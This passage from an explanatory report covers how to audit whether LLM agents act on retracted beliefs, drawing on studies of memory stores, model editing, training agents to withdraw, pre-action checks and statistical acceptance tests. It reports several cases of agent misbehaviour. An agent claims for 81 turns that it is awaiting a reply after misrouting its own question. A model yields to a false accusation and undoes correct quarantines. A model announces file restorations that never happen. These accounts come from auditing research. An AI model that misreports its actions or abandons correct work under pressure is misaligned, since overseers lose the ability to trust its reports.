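The contract does help explain errors. Alqithami proves that if a correct belief becomes incorrect under such a system, at least one of five things has happened: the program did not apply the required update, the certificate fails a check, the evidence was out of date or from another case, the evidence was false or misleading, or the contract permitted a bad update. An auditor with a full log can check the first three directly. To find out whether the evidence was false, someone still has to call the certification body.

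## Checking that a correction changes what the agent does

Suppose an auditor establishes that both of the supplier's certificates are for another company, and withdraws the belief that the supplier is eligible, along with everything that depended on it. The memory store is now correct, but the agent may still order from this supplier, because a language model produces its next action from its context window and its weights, and the old belief may remain in either.

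### Finding where the old belief survives

A correction that arrives in the middle of a session adds a line to the context window but removes nothing, so the window still contains the registry result, the agent's reasoning about it and perhaps a plan to order. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the wrong information.

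Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures don't show how often agents recover. A language model also did the annotation. They describe one log in which a false belief lasted for many turns. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake.

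Telling a model to look out for errors helps only partly. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added false information to questions that models could otherwise answer. The models followed it 31% of the time even when told to correct it.

Summaries are the second route. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, systems that replace a fact rarely re-examine the summaries, skills and commitments derived from it. Rewriting a summary may not remove the error either. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), models wrote articles after reading either earlier generated articles or outside replacements. The generated articles led to more complete false claims but fewer explicit endorsements of them, though the effect varied between facts and models. An agent's summary might keep "the registry reportedly lists the supplier as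 certified", and a later session might drop "reportedly".

The third route is the weights. An auditor can separate the three by giving the same task to copies of the agent under different conditions:

| Run | Where the old belief could come from |
|---|---|
| New session, empty memory store | The weights |
| New session, corrected memory store | The weights or the store, including its summaries |
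| Old session, continued after the correction | The weights, the store or the context window |

If the old belief first appears in the second run, the auditor should search the store for summaries and copies that the withdrawal missed. If it first appears in the third run, starting a new session may be enough. As before, each condition needs several runs.

### Asking about the belief and setting a task

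The auditor can reuse the three kinds of prompt from the earlier tests under each condition. For the supplier, the auditor could ask directly whether it is certified, ask a question that assumes it is (such as which of its certificates expires first), and, without mentioning certificates, ask the agent to order the part.

A direct question is usually the easiest test for an agent to pass, as the STALE results showed. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found the same pattern in eight models, including frontier systems. Models that reliably corrected a false premise when asked about it directly often went along with the same premise during a routine task. A right answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked.

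For the ordering task, the auditor should inspect the purchasing system as well as the agent's message, because the message may report a change that never happened. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which an operator falsely told GPT-5.6 Sol that it had quarantined two files by mistake. In the agent program Claude Code, the model first refused to release the files, then gave in under pressure and had a helper release them. In a second program, Hermes, it announced that a helper was restoring the files, but the session ended with the files still in quarantine.

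An agent can also make the right decision but introduce an error in a related document. The survey *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports on an agent that made the right decision on a fee waiver, but whose instructions to loan staff allowed a larger waiver than the bank had approved. After a correction, the supplier test should cover any emails and instructions the agent drafts as well as the order.

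### Why a dependency record does not reach the weights

A belief learned in training has no recorded justification. Training on many documents adjusts a huge number of weights a little at a time, and the same weights affect the model's other answers. A truth maintenance system can therefore find every note that depends on the registry lookup, but it can't identify which weights to change. This is why repairing the store in MemoRepair's tests barely affected what the model had already learned.

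An agent that relies on a language model for background knowledge could reintroduce a retracted finding after someone has removed it from the store, because the model may not recognize the retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), models identified only 12% to 18% of high-profile retracted articles as retracted, and wrongly reported a retraction for 0.1% of the other articles tested. Their training data probably included many reports of the high-profile retractions, but the models apparently could not connect those reports to the articles' titles and abstracts.

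A correction in the context window can override what the model learned in training, but only if the model follows it. Alternatively, developers can use model editing, which changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular prompt.

### What a rational edit would have to change

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Peter Hase and colleagues argue that researchers have no agreed standard for judging whether an edited model has revised its beliefs rationally. They list twelve open problems of three kinds.

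It can be unclear what an edit to a model's beliefs should change. Suppose an edit adds the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both could be Canadian, or both could come from a third country. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, which researchers seldom measure. And an edit usually comes without a source or supporting evidence, so there is no basis for deciding how confident the model should be in it.

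Corrections are also hard to test. If a model learns that a new species is a vertebrate, it should probably change its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Most tests also replace true answers with false ones, whereas an auditor needs to correct false answers. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake.

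The remaining problems concern whether a language model has beliefs that anyone can edit. The model may imitate different authors in different contexts, so an edit could change what one imitated author asserts and leave the others alone. It is also unclear whether learning to predict the next word teaches a model how to revise its beliefs. Finally, a model can express uncertainty in words or through the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and an edit may change one but not the other.

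To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which, for example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. If u stands for the possible places of education, the probability of an occupation d for a person s is

p(d | s) = Σᵤ p(d | u) p(u | s)

An edit to the place of education changes p(u | s), so it should also change the probabilities of the occupations. Researchers trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences from this world, edited it, and compared its answers with the calculated probabilities. The edited model always gave the new place of education. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. Because the model was so small, this figure is weak evidence of how a frontier model would do. But the experiment shows that an edit can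 succeed completely on the prompt it targets without correctly updating the answers that depend on it.

### Whether newer editing methods do better

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine recent methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one example, an edit changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English. They then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and to judge whether the new statement was true. The table shows the results for one of the methods, MEMIT, with Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of facts:

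| Facts | Gives the new answer after "is" | Gives the new answer after "is not" | Judges the new statement true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |

On the first set, the edited model produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but labeled it true only 37.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing mostly links a name to a word without changing what the model treats as true. The true-or-false results are stronger evidence for this than the results on negated questions. Liu and colleagues overstate the latter when they say every method fails on such questions, since on Wiki-Counterfact the new answer seldom appeared after "is not".

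Models also have difficulty with the consequences of an edited fact. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high success on the edited facts but much lower accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning from them, with larger gaps in smaller models. An edit can also change facts that it should leave alone. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a player who changes teams. Facts that depend on the team should change, but the player's nationality should not. The first error corresponds to a leak in a memory store, and the second to an over-withdrawal.

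The most encouraging results come from a slower method, training the model on generated documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents describing a world in which a chosen false fact was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used the new temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Across 24 such facts, the model often kept the inserted belief when another model argued with it or when it was told to reason from first principles. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity, were much weaker. AlphaEdit, a direct editing method, did poorly throughout. Instructions in the prompt worked well in tasks, but the model often gave up the belief when challenged.

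Training on documents can therefore teach a model a belief along with its consequences, but someone first has to write a consistent account of those consequences. In the supplier example, correcting the agent's belief about one certificate would take a training run. A company that fine-tunes its own agent would do better to keep such facts in the memory store, where it can withdraw them, than in the training data.

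### Training agents to withdraw

Training can instead teach an agent the general skill of withdrawing what has lost its support. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 3,000 purchasing scenarios from NAQD Env, the benchmark on which untrained models withdrew almost nothing. One version of the model learned from the original scenarios. Three others learned from an enriched set, which added actions with alternative support and permissions that depended on other permissions. These are the results on kinds of scenario left out of the training:

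| Measure | Before training | Original scenarios | Enriched scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal recall | 3% | 47% | 66–86% |
| Wrongly withdrew an action that still had support | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 0–1 of 34 |
| Withdrew an action whose permission had fallen | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 | 26–41 of 55 |
| Kept an action whose permission was independent | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6–9 of 18 |
| Limited the last action in a forbidden combination | 5 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0–3 of 19 |

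The model trained on the original scenarios behaved as if every reason were necessary, which is the same error as putting both certificates in a single list in the record. Its training had included no cases with alternative reasons for the same conclusion. Adding examples in which a conclusion still had support after losing one reason probably fixed this, but the enriched set differed in other ways too, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

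The enriched models improved at withdrawing dependent permissions, but they also withdrew more of the independent ones. They seem to have become more willing to withdraw permissions without reliably learning which ones depended on which. All four trained models handled forbidden combinations, which were in neither training set, worse than the original model did. None of the four reported any illegitimate events, such as a forged permission, although about a quarter of the training steps included such reports, and Abouzahra could not find the reason.

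Each version had only one training run, and the untrained model ran in a more compressed form, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The best enriched model agreed with the correct decisions 92% of the time in these scenarios but proposed at least one unsafe action in 30% of them, so the average score does not reveal errors that would matter in an audit.

### A check between the decision and the action

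Abouzahra also replayed the models' answers through a program that blocked any action that broke the rules. No violation got through, but the program could read the simulator's true state, and no company has that information. The models' proposals were still as unsafe as before.

Blocking an action also leaves the belief behind it in the store, where it can cause the same proposal tomorrow. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, designed a check that repairs the belief too. MemTX's gate holds back irreversible actions while a belief is tentative, whereas StateWise also questions beliefs the agent has long relied on. When a coding agent proposes an action with outside effects, StateWise does the following:

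1. Change or remove one retrieved record at a time and have the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record was critical to the decision.
2. Check whether the critical records are still valid, by reading the current state of the system or by asking the developer.
3. Save any correction with its evidence and the situations it applies to, and keep the old version as history.
4. Have the agent plan again from the corrected records, and run a separate safety check on the new proposal.

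In one example, an old note wrongly lists a branch of the code as unprotected, so the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history. StateWise checks the branch and corrects the note, and the agent opens a request for review instead. On 150 coding tasks with corrupted records, agents acted correctly 93.3% of the time with StateWise and 38.7% without it. With StateWise, they took no unsafe actions.

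Changing one record at a time has the same weakness as deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. If two certificates on file each support the same conclusion, changing one leaves the other in place, so neither looks critical, even when both are false. Recorded justifications would show that the check has to remove both together. Peng and colleagues also rely on facts that a program can look up, such as the status of a branch, and a program can't verify a supplier's promise about next month that way.

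### What random spot checks achieve

A company that can't check every action can check a random sample. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Steps into One* for agents that save the result of several reasoning steps and reuse it as a single answer, which becomes wrong when the facts behind it change. They simulated streams of 200,000 questions using recorded answers from five open models, and an exact checker audited a random 10% of the relevant uses.

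If each use has a chance p of an audit, the expected number of errors before the first one the audit catches is

1/p − 1

With p = 0.1, about nine errors get through before one is caught. If 25% of uses produced an error, the first catch would take 40 uses on average. A single error doesn't prove that the facts have changed, since an accurate memory sometimes leads to a wrong answer too.

Most memory systems therefore keep a count of successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues show that giving them equal weight works badly. Suppose a memory normally fails 5% of the time, and a change in the facts raises this to 25%. If each failure adds 1 point of suspicion and each success removes 1, the average change per audit after the facts change is

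0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

Suspicion tends to fall even though the memory has become five times less reliable. If a failure counts for 7 points instead, the average is −0.6 for the sound memory and +1.0 for the outdated one, so a threshold can separate them. The best ratio comes from the two failure rates, q₀ before and q₁ after:

points per failure / points per success = ln(q₁/q₀) / ln((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)) ≈ 6.8

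Two counting rules modelled on existing systems left about half of 156 outdated memories in use at the end of the stream, and took about 4,000 uses on average to retire one. Rules with weights fitted to each memory left 2% in use and took 67 uses on average.

Spot checks work best as a backup to notices of change. When notices covered every change, discarding the affected memories prevented all outdated answers. When notices covered only half the changes, discarding alone allowed 325 outdated answers per 10,000 questions, and adding certification and audits reduced this to 28. With no notices, the figures were 810 and 66.

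These results depend on a checker that always knows the right answer and a memory that the agent uses often. The supplier agent chooses a supplier for this part only once, so a 10% spot check would miss that decision nine times out of ten. The company should therefore check every irreversible order.

### An acceptance test

Before a company relies on an agent's corrections, it can plant beliefs in the agent, retract them, and count how often the agent acts on the retraction. Each trial uses a fresh copy of the agent. The tester first confirms that the agent relies on the planted belief, because an agent that never used it would pass without withdrawing anything. The tester then retracts the belief, lets the agent continue working, gives it a task that depends on the retraction, and checks the result in the purchasing system.

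Each planted belief should be a known number of justifications away from the tested conclusion. In Tether's tests, agents with plain notes did worse as this distance grew. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* also reports simulations in which reviewing only the direct uses of a changed fact often left a plan wrong, while following links between decisions repaired it more reliably.

| Trial | Right result | Error to count |
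|---|---|---|
| Retract the only support, one link away | Withdraw the conclusion | Leak |
| Retract the only support, two links away | Withdraw the conclusion | Leak |
| Retract the only support, three or more links away | Withdraw the conclusion | Leak |
| Retract one of two independent supports | Keep the conclusion | Over-withdrawal |
| Retract an unrelated belief | Keep the conclusion | Over-withdrawal |
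| Claim without evidence that a true belief is false | Keep the conclusion | Over-withdrawal |
| Retract a support, then restore it | Bring the conclusion back | Over-withdrawal |

The false claim tests whether an agent will undo correct work because someone told it to, as happened in the quarantine case. Without this control, an agent that obeys every retraction would look ideal.

The test report should give leaks, over-withdrawals and resource use as separate figures. Lin and colleagues propose a similar division for any change to an agent's memory. They record the remaining loss on the task the change was meant to fix, the added loss on other tasks, and the resources used. In their three-project example, a notice invalidates the audit receipt. An agent that keeps its old plan has an expected loss of 1/4. Correcting only the receipt lowers the loss to zero, while also resetting the completed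 work leaves a loss of 1/8, because the agent repeats work it had already finished in half the cases. A combined score would place the reset halfway between keeping the old plan and correcting only the receipt, even though the reset has no leaks. Resource use should include model calls, repeated checks and the time of any people the agent consults.

A perfect result still leaves room for error. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

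(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With no leaks in 300 trials, the company can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%. An agent with a 1% leak rate would still act on about 100 withdrawn beliefs in 10,000 similar cases. One leak in the 300 trials would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a leak.

All 300 trials must test for leaks. The controls detect only over-withdrawals, so they need a separate calculation. If the company divides the 300 trials equally between the three distances, each distance has 100 trials and a limit of about 3%. The trials must also be independent. Running 30 planted histories ten times each gives 300 results, but if the agent always does the same thing with the same history, they count as only 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5%.

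The limit applies only to the agent as tested and to cases like the planted ones. A new model, prompt or memory program can change how the agent handles a retraction, so the company should repeat the test whenever one of them changes.
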